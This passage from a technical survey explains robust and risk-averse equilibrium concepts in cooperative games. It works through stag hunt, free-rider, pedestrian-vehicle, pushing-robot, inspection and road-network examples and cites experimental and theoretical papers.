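This calculation assumes that the extra caution comes from aversion to betrayal, but it might instead come from a dislike of ambiguity, that is, of not knowing the probabilities. Bohnet and colleagues had argued that ambiguity should not matter in their design, because a minimum probability expresses a preference rather than a guess about the true probability. *Social and strategic ambiguity versus betrayal aversion* (Li, Turmunkh and Wakker, 2020) shows theoretically that it can matter. In its experiment, ambiguity about other people's behaviour, rather than betrayal aversion, could explain the findings. Strategic complexity also made people less sensitive to differences in likelihood. On this account, people treat human sources of uncertainty differently because they find them harder to assess, not because they fear betrayal.

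Other experiments have found the opposite of betrayal aversion. In *Betrayal aversion versus principled trustfulness* (2012), participants with a 46% chance of getting their money back took the risk more often in a trust game than in a lottery. The probability also had less influence on their decision to trust than on their decision to gamble. *Does betrayal aversion really guide trust decisions towards strangers?* reports two laboratory studies, with 841 participants in total, that equalised people's perceived chances of winning in the two games. Neither study showed betrayal aversion, and people again risked more on a person than on a lottery. One proposed reason is that people feel uneasy signalling distrust, even toward someone they do not expect to be trustworthy.

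So the source of a risk seems to matter to people, but the direction of the effect depends on the experiment's design. In the trust game, the second player earns $22 by letting the chooser down and $15 by being fair, whereas a cook in a shared kitchen who follows a different convention gains nothing from the mix-up. Betrayal aversion is therefore more relevant to free-riding than to clashing conventions.

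The most direct evidence in its favour comes from *What you don't know won't hurt you*, which does not rely on comparing a person with a lottery. The experiment kept the probability of betrayal constant and varied whether investors could find out about a betrayal. When they could, they invested about one-third less.

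## Objectives and equilibria for players who guard against a partner's deviations

The most cautious way to plan around a partner is to assume that it will do whatever hurts the agent most. A security strategy is the strategy with the best guaranteed payoff under that assumption. If U(x, a) is the agent's expected payoff when it follows strategy x and its partner takes action a, a security strategy maximises

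min_a U(x, a)

In the free-rider game the security strategy is to work, and in the stag hunt it is to hunt hare. Sometimes a player gets the best guarantee by acting at random. If two players each score 1 for saying the same word, "heads" or "tails", neither word guarantees a point, but a player who chooses by tossing a coin can expect 0.5 with any partner.

A security strategy requires no forecast of the partner and can be found quickly by linear programming. In two-player games of pure conflict, it is also a Nash equilibrium strategy, because the opponent gains from hurting the player. In a cooperative game, a partner who hurts the agent usually loses as well, so assuming the worst case ignores most of what the agent knows about sensible partners. Researchers have proposed two milder objectives. One limits the worst case to behaviour within a fixed distance of what the agent expects, and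 the other allows any behaviour but subtracts less from the agent's payoff when the behaviour is implausible.

### A worst case within a radius

An ambiguity set is the set of partner behaviours that an agent guards against. Lanzetti, Fricker and colleagues (2025), in *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport*, centre this set on the partner's expected strategy q and include every strategy p within a distance r of it. The agent then maximises

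min U(x, p), over all p with W(p, q) ≤ r

where W is the distance. Suppose a hunter expects its partner to hunt stag with probability 0.9, and r is 0.2. In the worst case the partner hunts stag with probability 0.7, so going for the stag is worth 2.8 instead of 3.6. At r = 0.4 it is worth 2, the same as the hare.

A partner might deviate because it misjudges the game, runs out of computing time or makes mistakes. Lanzetti and colleagues argue that modelling all these causes at once is very difficult, so they guard against the resulting behaviour without modelling its causes.

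Their distance comes from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving material with the least work. It treats q as piles of earth, one per action, each as large as the action's probability. The designer chooses a distance d(a, b) between every two actions. Moving an amount m of earth from a to b takes m × d(a, b) work, and W(p, q) is the least total work needed to turn the piles of q into those of p. (The paper also allows versions that raise the distances to a power.) If every two different actions are 1 apart, W is the total variation distance that Shi and colleagues used for the environment.

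With three or more actions, the distances can be chosen to reflect which deviations are plausible. Suppose the partner is a cook who can stand at the left, middle or right of a counter, with neighbouring places 1 apart and the two ends 2 apart. If the agent expects the cook on the left, a radius of 0.2 allows a probability of up to 0.2 for the middle, but only up to 0.1 for the right. When there are several partners, the set covers their joint behaviour, so the agent also guards against partners who deviate together.

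The agent still needs an expected strategy q, which the equilibrium supplies. In a strategically robust equilibrium, every player i has a strategy x_i* that maximises

min U_i(x_i, p), over all p with W(p, x_j*) ≤ r

where x_j* is the other player's equilibrium strategy. Both players carry out their equilibrium strategies, and the deviations are only something they prepare for. With r = 0 the ambiguity set contains nothing but x_j*, and the definition becomes that of a Nash equilibrium. When r is large enough to take in every possible strategy, the players use security strategies. In two-player games of pure conflict r makes no difference, because the two extremes coincide.

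### The pedestrian game

Lanzetti and colleagues illustrate the idea with a father and daughter who want to cross a street as an autonomous vehicle approaches. The vehicle can maintain its speed, decelerate or stop, and the family can wait or cross. In a collision at full speed, the vehicle loses 50 and the family loses 100. The vehicle receives 0 if it stops. The other payoffs in this table are illustrative, but they give the same equilibria as the paper's and the same thresholds to two decimal places. Each cell lists the vehicle's payoff first.

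| | Family waits | Family crosses |
|---|---|---|
| **Maintain** | 10, −2 | −50, −100 |
| **Decelerate** | 8.5, −2 | −4.5, −30 |
| **Stop** | 0, −2 | 0, 10 |

The game has three Nash equilibria: (Maintain, Wait), (Stop, Cross) and one in which both sides randomise. The vehicle does best in (Maintain, Wait), as long as nobody steps into the road. If both sides play their security strategies, Stop and Wait, nobody moves. (Decelerate, Wait) is not a Nash equilibrium, because if the family is certain to wait, the vehicle gains 1.5 by maintaining its speed.

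Now suppose that each side guards against deviations of size r, with all different actions 1 apart. If the vehicle expects the family to wait, the worst case is that the family crosses with probability r. The vehicle's options are then worth:

- Maintain: 10(1 − r) − 50r = 10 − 60r
- Decelerate: 8.5(1 − r) − 4.5r = 8.5 − 13r
- Stop: 0

Maintaining speed is best for the vehicle up to r ≈ 0.03, decelerating from there to r ≈ 0.65, and stopping above that. If the family expects the vehicle to stop, the worst case is that the vehicle maintains its speed with probability r, which makes crossing worth 10 − 110r. Above r ≈ 0.11 this is less than −2, the payoff for waiting, so the family waits even when it expects the vehicle to stop. (Stop, Cross) is then no longer an equilibrium, and the randomised equilibrium also disappears.

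| Radius r | Strategically robust equilibria |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.03 | (Maintain, Wait), (Stop, Cross), one randomised |
| 0.03 to 0.11 | (Decelerate, Wait), (Stop, Cross), one randomised |
| 0.11 to 0.65 | (Decelerate, Wait) |
| Above 0.65 | (Stop, Wait) |

Slowing down lowers the vehicle's payoff only slightly when families wait, and once about 3% of them cross, it gives a higher average payoff than maintaining speed, with less variation. Lanzetti and colleagues suggest that most human drivers would slow down too, though they have no driving data. The range from 0.11 to 0.65 is wide, so a designer would not have to choose r precisely. The distances between actions also matter. If Stop and Maintain were 2 apart and neighbouring speeds 1 apart, the same radius would shift only half as much probability from Stop to Maintain, and (Stop, Cross) would remain an equilibrium until r ≈ 0.22.

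Reinhard Selten introduced an earlier way to account for mistakes, trembling-hand perfection, in 1975. It keeps only the Nash equilibria that survive when players make every possible mistake with some tiny probability, as that probability shrinks to zero. It cannot produce (Decelerate, Wait), which is not a Nash equilibrium. It also doesn't remove (Maintain, Wait), because a small enough chance of someone crossing gives the vehicle no reason to slow down. Lanzetti and colleagues keep the deviations at a fixed size, so their definition can create equilibria as well as remove them.

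### A penalty in place of a radius

The other objective lets the worst-case partner behave in any way, but adds a penalty that grows as p moves away from q:

min_p [ U(x, p) + (1/τ) KL(p, q) ]

One can picture an adversary who chooses p to make the total as low as possible. The penalty raises the total, so the adversary deviates from q only where the damage to the agent is worth it. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far p is from q:

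KL(p, q) = Σ_a p(a) ln( p(a) / q(a) )

It is zero when p and q are the same, and large when p often takes actions that are rare under q. The parameter τ is the degree of strategic risk aversion, the extra weight an agent gives to bad outcomes from its partner's choices. A higher τ makes the penalty smaller and the agent more cautious.

The minimum has a closed form, which is the entropic risk from the previous section. To derive it, write U(a) for the agent's payoff when the partner takes action a, averaged over the agent's own random choices. The probabilities p(a) have to add up to 1, so one adds a multiplier λ for that constraint and sets the derivative with respect to each p(a) to zero:

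U(a) + (1/τ) [ ln( p(a)/q(a) ) + 1 ] + λ = 0

Solving for p(a) shows that it is proportional to q(a) exp(−τU(a)). Dividing by the sum of these terms, Z = E_q[exp(−τU)], makes the probabilities add up to 1:

p*(a) = q(a) exp(−τU(a)) / Z

The worst-case partner is therefore the expected partner with extra weight on the actions that hurt the agent. Taking logarithms gives ln(p*(a)/q(a)) = −τU(a) − ln Z, so the penalty equals −E_{p*}[U] − (1/τ) ln Z. Adding the expected payoff E_{p*}[U] cancels the first term and leaves

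−(1/τ) ln E_q[exp(−τU)]

Take the hunter whose partner hunts stag with probability 0.9. On average, stag is worth 3.6. With τ = 1 its value is

−ln(0.9e⁻⁴ + 0.1) ≈ −ln(0.0165 + 0.1) ≈ 2.15

The worst-case partner hunts hare with probability 0.1/0.1165, or about 0.86. With that partner, stag yields 0.57 on average, and the penalty adds 1.58, which again makes 2.15. The hunter still prefers stag, because hare is worth 2. With τ = 2, stag is worth 1.15, so the hunter switches to hare.

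The effect of τ depends on the units of the payoffs. If every payoff in the stag hunt doubles and τ stays at 1, the value of stag rises only from 2.15 to 2.30, while the value of hare rises from 2 to 4. The hunter therefore switches to hare, although only the units have changed. A designer who rescales the rewards must also rescale τ, and the same τ may have quite different effects in different games. A radius avoids this problem because doubling the payoffs doubles every worst-case value, which doesn't change the choice.

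Gonzales and colleagues use this difference to compare the two objectives. A penalty that is zero inside an ambiguity set and infinite outside it reproduces the radius exactly, so equilibria with a radius are a special case of equilibria with a penalty. The reverse is false because no ambiguity set can reproduce entropic risk, which does not always double when the payoffs double, as the worst case over a set does.

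The order of averaging also matters. If the agent averages over its own random choices first, as above, a coin toss between "heads" and "tails" carries no risk and is worth 0.5 for any τ. Mazumdar and colleagues call this aggregate risk aversion. They also analyse an action-dependent version, which applies the risk formula to each of the agent's actions and then averages the results. If the partner is equally likely to say either word and τ is 2, each word is worth about 0.28 under this version. The coin toss is worth the same, so hedging does not increase the agent's value.

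### Actions outside the expected plan

If q gives an action zero probability, the KL divergence is infinite for any p that uses it, so the adversary can never choose that action, even when τ is high. A hunter who is certain that its partner will hunt stag values stag at 4, whether τ is 0.1 or 1,000. Both players hunting stag therefore remains an equilibrium however cautious the players are, and so does (Maintain, Wait) in the pedestrian game. With a transport distance, moving probability to an unused action adds only a finite distance. The same hunter then values stag at 4(1 − r) and prefers hare once r exceeds 0.5. Lanzetti and colleagues chose optimal transport partly for this reason.

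This gap in the KL penalty is serious for an agent that will meet strangers, since a stranger may well do things that the agent's training partner never did. Modelling bounded rationality, which here means random deviation from the best action, fills part of the gap. A model can produce these deviations by giving each player a bonus of ε times the entropy of its strategy, −Σ x(a) ln x(a), which is highest when all actions are equally likely. A player who maximises its payoff plus this bonus follows the logit rule, choosing each action with probability proportional to exp(value/ε). Every action keeps some probability, and a higher ε means more randomness.

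Suppose the partner values stag at 4 and hare at 2, and ε is 0.5. Under the logit rule, the partner hunts hare with probability 1/(1 + e⁴), or about 0.018. Even this small probability can change a cautious agent's choice. An agent with τ = 1 values stag at about 3.3, but one with τ = 3 values it at about 1.3 and hunts hare.

The protection is uneven, though, because the logit rule makes an action less likely the more the partner would lose by taking it. For small ε, an action that would lower the partner's payoff by g has probability about exp(−g/ε), and an adversary who switches to it completely incurs a penalty of about g/(ετ). In the pedestrian game, a family that is sure the vehicle will maintain its speed would lose 98 by crossing. With ε = 5 and τ = 0.1, the penalty is 196. Crossing would reduce the vehicle's payoff by only 60, so the adversary does not make the family cross, and the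 vehicle maintains its speed. With τ = 0.5, the penalty falls to about 39, and the value of maintaining speed drops to about −11.

This makes sense for partners who understand the situation and occasionally make mistakes, but less so for a partner who learned a different convention or a pedestrian who hasn't seen the car. Such a partner may consistently take an action that is very bad for it.

### Risk-averse quantal response equilibrium

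A risk-averse quantal response equilibrium (RQE) combines strategic risk aversion with bounded rationality. In the version that Qu and colleagues use, player i maximises

−(1/τ) ln E[exp(−τ U_i(x_i, a_j))] + ε × entropy(x_i), with a_j drawn from x_j*

and an RQE is a set of strategies from which no player can increase this quantity by changing only its own. Mazumdar and colleagues introduced the concept and allow other penalties and other bonuses for randomness. Its limits are familiar solutions:

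| Caution τ | Randomness ε | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Approaches 0 | Approaches 0 | Nash equilibrium |
| Approaches 0 | Stays positive | Quantal response equilibrium |
| Grows without limit | Approaches 0 | Security strategies |

Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced the quantal response equilibrium in 1995. In this equilibrium, players make errors and allow for each other's errors, but care only about their average payoff. They approach completely random play as ε grows, whereas players approach security strategies as r or τ grows.

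The last limit in the table holds only if the product ετ also grows. The penalty for switching to an action that lowers the partner's payoff by g is about g/(ετ). If ε shrinks faster than τ grows, this penalty grows, and the players can keep hunting stag as if there were no risk.

The papers use the same letters for different things, and sometimes in opposite directions:

| Paper | Size of the ambiguity set | Caution | Randomness |
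|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols used here | r | τ, higher is more cautious | ε, higher is more random |
| Lanzetti and colleagues | ε | – | – |
| Mazumdar and colleagues | – | τ, same direction | ε, same direction |
| Qu and colleagues | – | τ, same direction | ε, same direction |
| Gonzales and colleagues | – | τ, same direction | ε, higher is less random |

Gonzales and colleagues write RQRE instead of RQE, and their ε corresponds to 1/ε here. Like Mazumdar and colleagues, they write the objective as a loss that players minimise, which reverses the signs.

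### Existence and computation

Strategically robust equilibria exist as broadly as Nash equilibria. Lanzetti and colleagues prove that one exists whenever each player has finitely many actions, and also for continuous actions if the action sets are closed and bounded and the payoffs are continuous. For a fixed partner strategy p, the agent's expected payoff is linear in its own strategy, so its minimum over the p in the ambiguity set is concave. The ambiguity set also moves smoothly when its centre moves. Together, these two properties allow a standard fixed-point theorem to be applied. Mazumdar and colleagues prove that RQE exist in games with finitely many actions, again because each player's optimization problem has a well-behaved shape.

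Computation is harder. Finding even an approximate Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, and a complete problem is at least as hard as any other in the class. Computer scientists take this as a sign that no fast method works for all games. The robust version looks worse still, because an ambiguity set contains infinitely many behaviours, and measuring a single distance means solving a transport problem. Lanzetti and colleagues prove that it also lies in PPAD, so it is no harder than finding a Nash equilibrium. Their main step replaces the worst case over the ambiguity set with

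max_{λ ≥ 0} { −λr + E_{a∼q} [ min_b ( U(x, b) + λ d(a, b) ) ] }

Here an adversary sees the action a that the partner would have taken, replaces it with b, and incurs a penalty of λ per unit of distance. In the stag hunt with a partner who is certain to hunt stag, the best penalty is λ = 4, and the formula gives 4 − 4r, as before. The inner minimum now runs over a finite list of actions, so the agent's problem becomes a linear program. For two players, the equilibrium conditions form a linear complementarity problem, which existing software for Nash equilibria can handle.

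To verify a Nash equilibrium, it is enough to check that no player would do better by switching to a single action. This check is not enough when players guard against deviations within a radius r, because a mixture can then do better than every action in it, as the coin toss does in the game of "heads" and "tails". Lanzetti and colleagues conjecture that robustness may nevertheless make equilibria easier to compute, since at the largest r they are security strategies, which are easy to find.

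Mazumdar and colleagues have a stronger result for RQE, which they can compute efficiently for any payoffs as long as the players are sufficiently cautious and random. For two players the condition is

ε₁τ₁ ≥ 1/(ε₂τ₂)

If both players have the same parameters, the condition becomes ετ ≥ 1. It does not depend on the payoffs, so a designer can check it before knowing the game.

The proof treats the adversaries as players, so a two-player game becomes a four-player game. All four use no-regret learning, in which a player's average payoff approaches what the best fixed strategy would have earned in hindsight. In most games, such learners only reach a coarse correlated equilibrium, where one player's choices may depend on another's and joint play can include actions that make no sense for a player on its own. When the condition holds, this correlation no longer matters, and averaging each player's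 strategy over the course of learning gives an RQE. For Markov games, Mazumdar and colleagues apply the same method at each state, working backward from the last step.

Caution alone would not be enough to make a game easy to solve. Two-player games of pure conflict normally are easy to solve, but entropic risk can remove the property that makes them so. In an example from Mazumdar and colleagues, one player's change of strategy makes both players better off by their own risk-adjusted measures, which cannot happen in a game of pure conflict.

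The condition can also require players to be very cautious. With ε = 0.1 for both players, τ has to be at least 10, and the hunter whose partner hunts stag with probability 0.9 then values stag at only 0.23, close to the worst case of 0. Players who make few errors and worry little about their partners fall outside the guarantee, as expected, because their equilibria are close to Nash equilibria, which are hard to compute. With more than two players the requirement is stricter, since each player's randomness has to outweigh the combined risk terms of all the others.

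Mazumdar and colleagues derive the simple form of the condition for two combinations. One pairs the KL penalty with a log-barrier bonus, Σ ln x(a), which penalizes near-zero probabilities more severely than entropy does. The other pairs entropy with the reverse KL divergence, which swaps p and q. The proof does not extend to the combination of ordinary KL and entropy in Qu and colleagues' definition, because the ordinary KL penalty changes too steeply near zero probability for entropy to offset it.

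### Stability under payoff errors

A learning agent has to estimate payoffs from experience, so its estimates always contain errors. Gonzales and colleagues show that even tiny errors can change which Nash equilibrium an algorithm selects. In their example, two players earn 1 if both choose A, α if both choose B, and 0 otherwise. Both choosing A and both choosing B are equilibria when α is close to 1. An algorithm that always selects the equilibrium with the higher payoff picks A for both players at α = 0.99 and B at α = 1.01. Any change in α that crosses 1, however small, switches both players' strategies.

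For RQE with entropic risk and an entropy bonus, Gonzales and colleagues derive a bound, which in the notation used here is

change in strategies ≤ c/(ε + τ²) × largest change in any payoff

where c is a constant. According to the formula, both randomness and caution make the equilibrium steadier. (The sentence that follows it in the paper has both directions reversed.)

The bound relies on the equilibrium being unique, which requires enough randomness. With risk-neutral players at α = 1, the game of A and B has three quantal response equilibria when ε is below 0.5, and an algorithm that has to choose among them can still jump. When ε is 0.5 or higher, there is only one equilibrium, but in it both players choose at random and match half the time. Caution without randomness does not make the equilibrium unique here. With the KL penalty and ε = 0, both choosing A and both choosing B remain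 equilibria for every τ, because neither player expects the other to deviate. I therefore read the stability result as a case for randomness more than for caution, and in a pure coordination game that randomness can greatly reduce the players' payoffs.

### Fitting human play in 13 games

Mazumdar and colleagues also checked whether the RQE they can compute efficiently resemble how people play. They took 13 two-player games from laboratory experiments, 12 from a 2008 study by Reinhard Selten and Thorsten Chmura and one from a 2003 study by Jacob Goeree, Charles Holt and Thomas Palfrey. Each player has two actions, and the games are lopsided versions of matching pennies, in which one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ. In the 2003 game, one player chooses between a fairly safe action that pays 200 or 160 and a risky one that pays 370 or 10. Goeree and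 colleagues had argued that both risk aversion and bounded rationality were needed to explain people's choices.

For every game, Mazumdar and colleagues found values of τ and ε that satisfy the condition for efficient computation and reproduce people's average play to within 1%. The condition therefore allows human-like behaviour. But average play in each game is just two numbers, the share of each side that chose its first action. The model has four parameters to adjust, a τ and an ε for each player, so a close fit is much easier to get than a correct prediction. A harder test would estimate the parameters from some of the games and use them to predict the others. It would also need games with a shared reward, since players in matching pennies have opposing interests and no reason to trust each other.

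## When caution toward a partner helps cooperation and when it prevents it

Players who share a reward have a reason to trust each other. Caution can either support their cooperation or destroy it, and the same calculation explains both effects.

### One calculation for two games

Suppose an agent guards against deviations within a radius r, where any two different actions are a distance of 1 apart. If a cook is certain that its partner will work, the worst case it guards against is that the partner works with probability 1 − r. Waiting is then worth 1 − r, while working is worth 0.6 whatever the partner does, so the cook works instead of waiting once r exceeds 0.4. As calculated earlier, a hunter who is certain that its partner will hunt stag switches to hare once r exceeds 0.5. Above these limits, both cooks always work and both hunters always hunt hare.

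In both games, a radius of r adds r to the confidence an agent needs before it relies on its partner. A cook waits only if it expects its partner to work with probability at least 0.6 + r, and a hunter goes for the stag only if it expects its partner to do the same with probability at least 0.5 + r. As r grows, agents that are less certain of their partners therefore stop relying on them sooner.

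With these payoffs, a radius of 0.45 would end free-riding in the kitchen and still let two hunters who fully trust each other hunt stag. But a hunter with that radius would choose hare if it thought its partner had a 10% chance of doing so. The gap between the radius that ends free-riding and the one that ends stag hunting also depends on the payoffs. If the hare were worth 2.5, even fully trusting hunters would stop hunting stag at r = 0.375, which is too small a radius to end free-riding.

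Entropic risk leads to more gradual changes, because a cautious agent can hedge by randomising. Suppose a cook works with probability x. Its payoff is 1 − 0.4x if the partner works and 0.6x if the partner waits, so raising x loses 0.4 per unit when the partner works and gains 0.6 per unit when the partner waits. A cautious cook multiplies the probability of each outcome by exp(−τ × payoff). If it never works, these payoffs are 1 and 0. When the partner works with probability q, never working is therefore best only if

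0.4 q e^(−τ) ≥ 0.6 (1 − q), or q ≥ 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4e^(−τ))

A hunter who always goes for the stag gets 4 or 0. Compared with hare, it gains 2 if the partner hunts stag and loses 2 otherwise. If the partner hunts stag with probability p, always hunting stag is best only if

p e^(−4τ) ≥ 1 − p, or p ≥ 1 / (1 + e^(−4τ))

| Caution τ | Lowest q at which a cook always waits | Lowest p at which a hunter always hunts stag |
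|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.9997 |

The numbers rise faster in the stag hunt mainly because its payoffs cover a range of 4 instead of 1. In the kitchen, τ = 4 raises the limit to 0.99.

At the other extreme, a cook always works only if q is at most 0.6, and a hunter always hunts hare only if p is at most 0.5, however cautious they are. In between, they randomise. A hunter whose partner hunts stag with probability 0.9 goes for the stag 55% of the time at τ = 1 and 27% of the time at τ = 2. (In the earlier example, the same hunter switched completely from stag to hare because it had to commit to one animal.)

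### Safe and risky cooperation

The opposite effects come from what an agent gains by cooperating:

| | Gain if the partner cooperates | Gain if the partner does not |
|---|---|---|
| Working instead of waiting | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| Hunting stag instead of hare | 2 | −2 |

A cautious agent gives more weight to the right-hand column. Caution therefore favours cooperation in the kitchen, where working is safe, and discourages it in the stag hunt, where hunting stag is risky. The effect of caution probably depends largely on whether cooperating is the safe choice, though two small games cannot prove a general rule.

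Economists reached a similar conclusion much earlier. James Dow and Sérgio Werlang in 1994, and Massimo Marinacci in 2000, defined equilibria for players who are uncertain about each other's behaviour. In 2002, Jürgen Eichberger and David Kelsey applied this approach to public goods in *Strategic Complements, Substitutes, and Ambiguity*. Efforts are strategic substitutes if more effort by one player makes effort less worthwhile for another, as with fetching onions, and strategic complements if it makes effort more worthwhile, as with hunting stag. The paper shows that in symmetric games where players benefit from each other's efforts, ambiguity about others' behaviour increases effort when efforts are substitutes and decreases it when they are complements.

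Caution can also help or badly hurt an unfamiliar partner, depending on the game. A cook who works out of caution raises a waiting partner's payoff from 0 to 1, whereas a hunter who chooses hare out of caution lowers a stag-hunting partner's payoff from 4 to 0.

When conventions are arbitrary, no choice is safe. In the lever game, if an agent is certain its partner will pull a particular full-value lever, it values that lever at 1 − r in the worst case and every other lever at zero. The agent keeps to its convention until r reaches about 0.90. Above that, it spreads its choices over all ten levers, which guarantees only about 0.10 points. Caution does not lead strangers to agree on the tenth lever, because that lever also pays only if the partner picks it.

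### Two robots and one load

Qu and colleagues prove that caution increases the expected shared reward in a class of games where efforts add up. Each player chooses an effort, which can be any number or list of numbers. The shared reward is a quadratic function of the summed efforts, with a single peak. Each player also has a private penalty that grows with the square of its own effort. At the RQE, the equilibrium between players who are both cautious and somewhat random, the expected shared reward rises strictly with the players' level of caution, τ, as long as τ is small enough for the risk to be finite.

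In their example, two robots push an object from 0 to a target at ā. The shared reward is −½(a₁ + a₂ − ā)², where a₁ and a₂ are the forces, and each robot has a private cost of ½a_i². Because the equilibrium rewards randomness, each robot's force varies around its mean with variance ε/2. Suppose one robot has mean force m and its partner has mean force m′. Applying the entropic risk formula to the partner's random force gives the first robot the objective

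−½ (m + m′ − ā)² / (1 − τε/2) − ½m²

apart from terms that do not depend on m. Caution works like a larger penalty for missing the target, since the robot gives extra weight to cases in which its partner's push leaves the object far away. Setting the derivative to zero, with both means equal, gives

m = ā / (3 − τε/2)

(The main text of the paper has τε instead of τε/2, but the calculation in its appendix leads to the formula here.)

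Without caution, each robot pushes with force ā/3, and the object stops a third of the way short on average. Each robot pushes no harder because it ignores how its effort benefits the other. If the two could agree on a force, they would both choose 0.4ā, which gives each the highest payoff. Caution leads them to this force when τε = 1.

| τε | Mean force of each robot | Average shortfall | Payoff of each robot, before the cost of noise |
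|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333ā | 0.333ā | −0.111ā² |
| 1 | 0.4ā | 0.2ā | −0.1ā² |
| 1.71 | 0.467ā | 0.067ā | −0.111ā² |
| Approaching 2 | 0.5ā | 0 | −0.125ā² |

The shared reward keeps improving as the shortfall shrinks, but each robot's own payoff peaks at τε = 1. When τε is above about 1.71, the robots work so hard that they would be better off without caution. The equilibrium exists only when τε is below 2, because the penalty becomes infinite at 2.

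Qu and colleagues call this a "free lunch", because robustness usually lowers average performance. But the comparison holds the randomness fixed. At any level of caution, the noise in the two forces lowers each robot's average performance by 0.75ε, while caution raises it by at most 0.011ā². A cautious, noisy pair therefore does better than a pair with neither caution nor noise only if ε is below about 0.015ā². With ε that small, reaching the best force requires a large τ, because τε has to equal 1.

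The proof first shows that if the partner's effort follows a normal distribution, so does the best response, and that the best response's spread does not depend on τ. Finding an equilibrium then reduces to an ordinary game in which players choose only their means. When the players have the same parameters, that game has a single Nash equilibrium. Differentiating this equilibrium with respect to τ shows that more caution always moves the total effort toward the target, though private costs keep it from reaching the target. Equilibria with other distributions might exist, but the theorem does not cover them.

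The result depends on the robots' efforts adding up, so one robot can make up for a weak push by the other. If they had to lift opposite ends of a table, lifting harder at one end would help little while the other end stayed on the floor.

### Equal effort without high effort

Qu and colleagues also prove that enough caution limits free-riding. This theorem covers two-player games with finitely many actions, a symmetric shared reward and the same private costs for both players, who also have the same τ and ε. If

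τ > C/δ²

the game has no equilibrium in which the players' expected costs differ by more than δ. The constant C depends on the payoffs and on ε. Halving the permitted difference requires four times as much caution.

The proof compares each player's objective with a pure worst-case objective. The bonus for randomness keeps the probability of every action above a fixed minimum, so the KL divergence between the partner's strategy and any other is at most a constant K, and the adversary's penalty is at most K/τ. As τ grows, each player therefore comes close to maximising its worst-case payoff plus the bonus. Because the game is symmetric, this objective is the same for both players, and the bonus gives it a single best strategy. Both players must choose strategies within a distance of it that shrinks in proportion to 1/√τ, so their strategies are close to each other, and so are their costs.

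The guarantee is loose. For the free-rider game with ε = 0.2, the steps of the proof give a C of about 12, so limiting the cost difference to 0.1 requires τ to be above 1,200. (The paper's explicit constant is smaller because one step leaves out a factor of 1/ε.) Free-riding disappears at a much lower τ. At τ = 0, this game has one symmetric equilibrium and two in which one cook does more of the work. As τ rises, the two lopsided equilibria move toward the symmetric one. Solving the equilibrium conditions for these payoffs shows that they merge with it at about τ = 0.8.

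The theorem limits the difference in effort but does not guarantee that effort will be high. The stag hunt also satisfies its assumptions, because each player's payoff is a shared reward, 6 if both hunt stag and 2 otherwise, minus 2 if that player hunts stag. At high τ and low ε, both players almost always hunt hare, so neither free-rides, but they miss the larger payoff from hunting stag together.

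Qu and colleagues explain their result by noting that a free-rider's worst case is a partner who stops working, which forces the free-rider to contribute. This reasoning works in the kitchen because one cook can make soup alone, but a hunter whose partner stops cooperating gains nothing by hunting stag.

### Coordination via robustification

Lanzetti and colleagues found that in several games, players who guard against other players' deviations up to a set size earn more than players in a Nash equilibrium, even when nobody deviates. They call this effect "coordination via robustification".

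One of their examples is the free-rider game. In its symmetric equilibrium, each cook works with probability 0.6 + r for r up to 0.4, and earns (0.6 + r)(1 − r) on average:

| Radius r | Probability that a cook works | Probability of no soup | Average payoff of each cook |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 16% | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 4% | 0.64 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0% | 0.60 |

A little caution makes it less likely that both cooks wait. With more caution, they more often both do work that only one needed to do, and the gain disappears.

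The gain is relative to the Nash equilibrium in which both cooks randomise. A worker and a waiter who trained together earn 1.6 between them, more than the 1.28 that two cautious cooks earn at r = 0.2. The lopsided equilibria still exist at r = 0.2, so training could end in one of them. A radius above 0.4 rules them out, and any two cooks trained that way earn 1.2 together, slightly more than the average of 1.1 when workers and waiters from different training runs were paired. In this kitchen, this much caution lowers the payoff with a training partner by a quarter and raises the average payoff with a stranger by about a tenth.

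The effect is larger in the inspection game, where an employee chooses whether to shirk or work and an employer chooses whether to inspect. Each cell lists the employee's payoff first.

| | Inspect | Do not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| **Shirk** | 0, −5 | 10, −10 |
| **Work** | 5, 0 | 5, 5 |

In the Nash equilibrium, the employee shirks half the time and the employer inspects half the time. The employee's average payoff is 5 and the employer's is −2.5. With a radius r below 0.5, the probabilities of shirking and inspection both fall to 0.5 − r. The employee fears extra inspections, so fewer actual inspections deter shirking. The employer fears extra shirking, so it will skip inspections only if the employee shirks less. At r = 0.25 the employee averages about 5.6 and the employer about 0.6, and just below r = 0.5 both get almost 5. Above r = 0.5, the employer inspects every time even though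 the employee always works, and the employer's payoff drops to 0.

Their third example is a road network in which two drivers travel from S to T. The main routes go through A and B. If the drivers take different routes, each trip takes 14 units of time. If both go through A it takes 19, and if both go through B it takes 20. A bridge between A and B then opens a shortcut. It takes 16 or 17 if the other driver is on a main route, and 22 if both drivers use it. (Crossing the bridge in the other direction always takes 19.)

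In the symmetric Nash equilibrium, the average trip takes 16.7 without the bridge and 17 with it. This is the Braess paradox, in which an extra road slows everyone down. With the bridge, each driver uses the shortcut 10% of the time. A driver who guards against deviations worries that the other will use the shortcut more often, which makes it less attractive. At r = 0.1 neither driver uses it, and the average trip takes 16.7 again. Lanzetti and colleagues find that robustness also shortens both drivers' trips in the equilibrium with the worst total travel time.

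Waiting for soup, shirking and taking the shortcut are all gambles on what the other player will do, and they all hurt that player. Caution makes these gambles less attractive, which can benefit both players. In the stag hunt, the gamble is hunting the stag, which helps the other player, so caution can prevent cooperation.

### The paradox of risk-averse returns

Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Price of Paranoia* that robustness to a partner's behaviour makes cooperation harder to sustain. They study stag hunts in which both players are still learning. A learning agent sometimes tries hare to explore, and its partner cannot easily tell this from a lasting change of strategy. If the partner reacts by hunting hare more often, the first agent's stag hunts fail more often, and it also moves toward hare.

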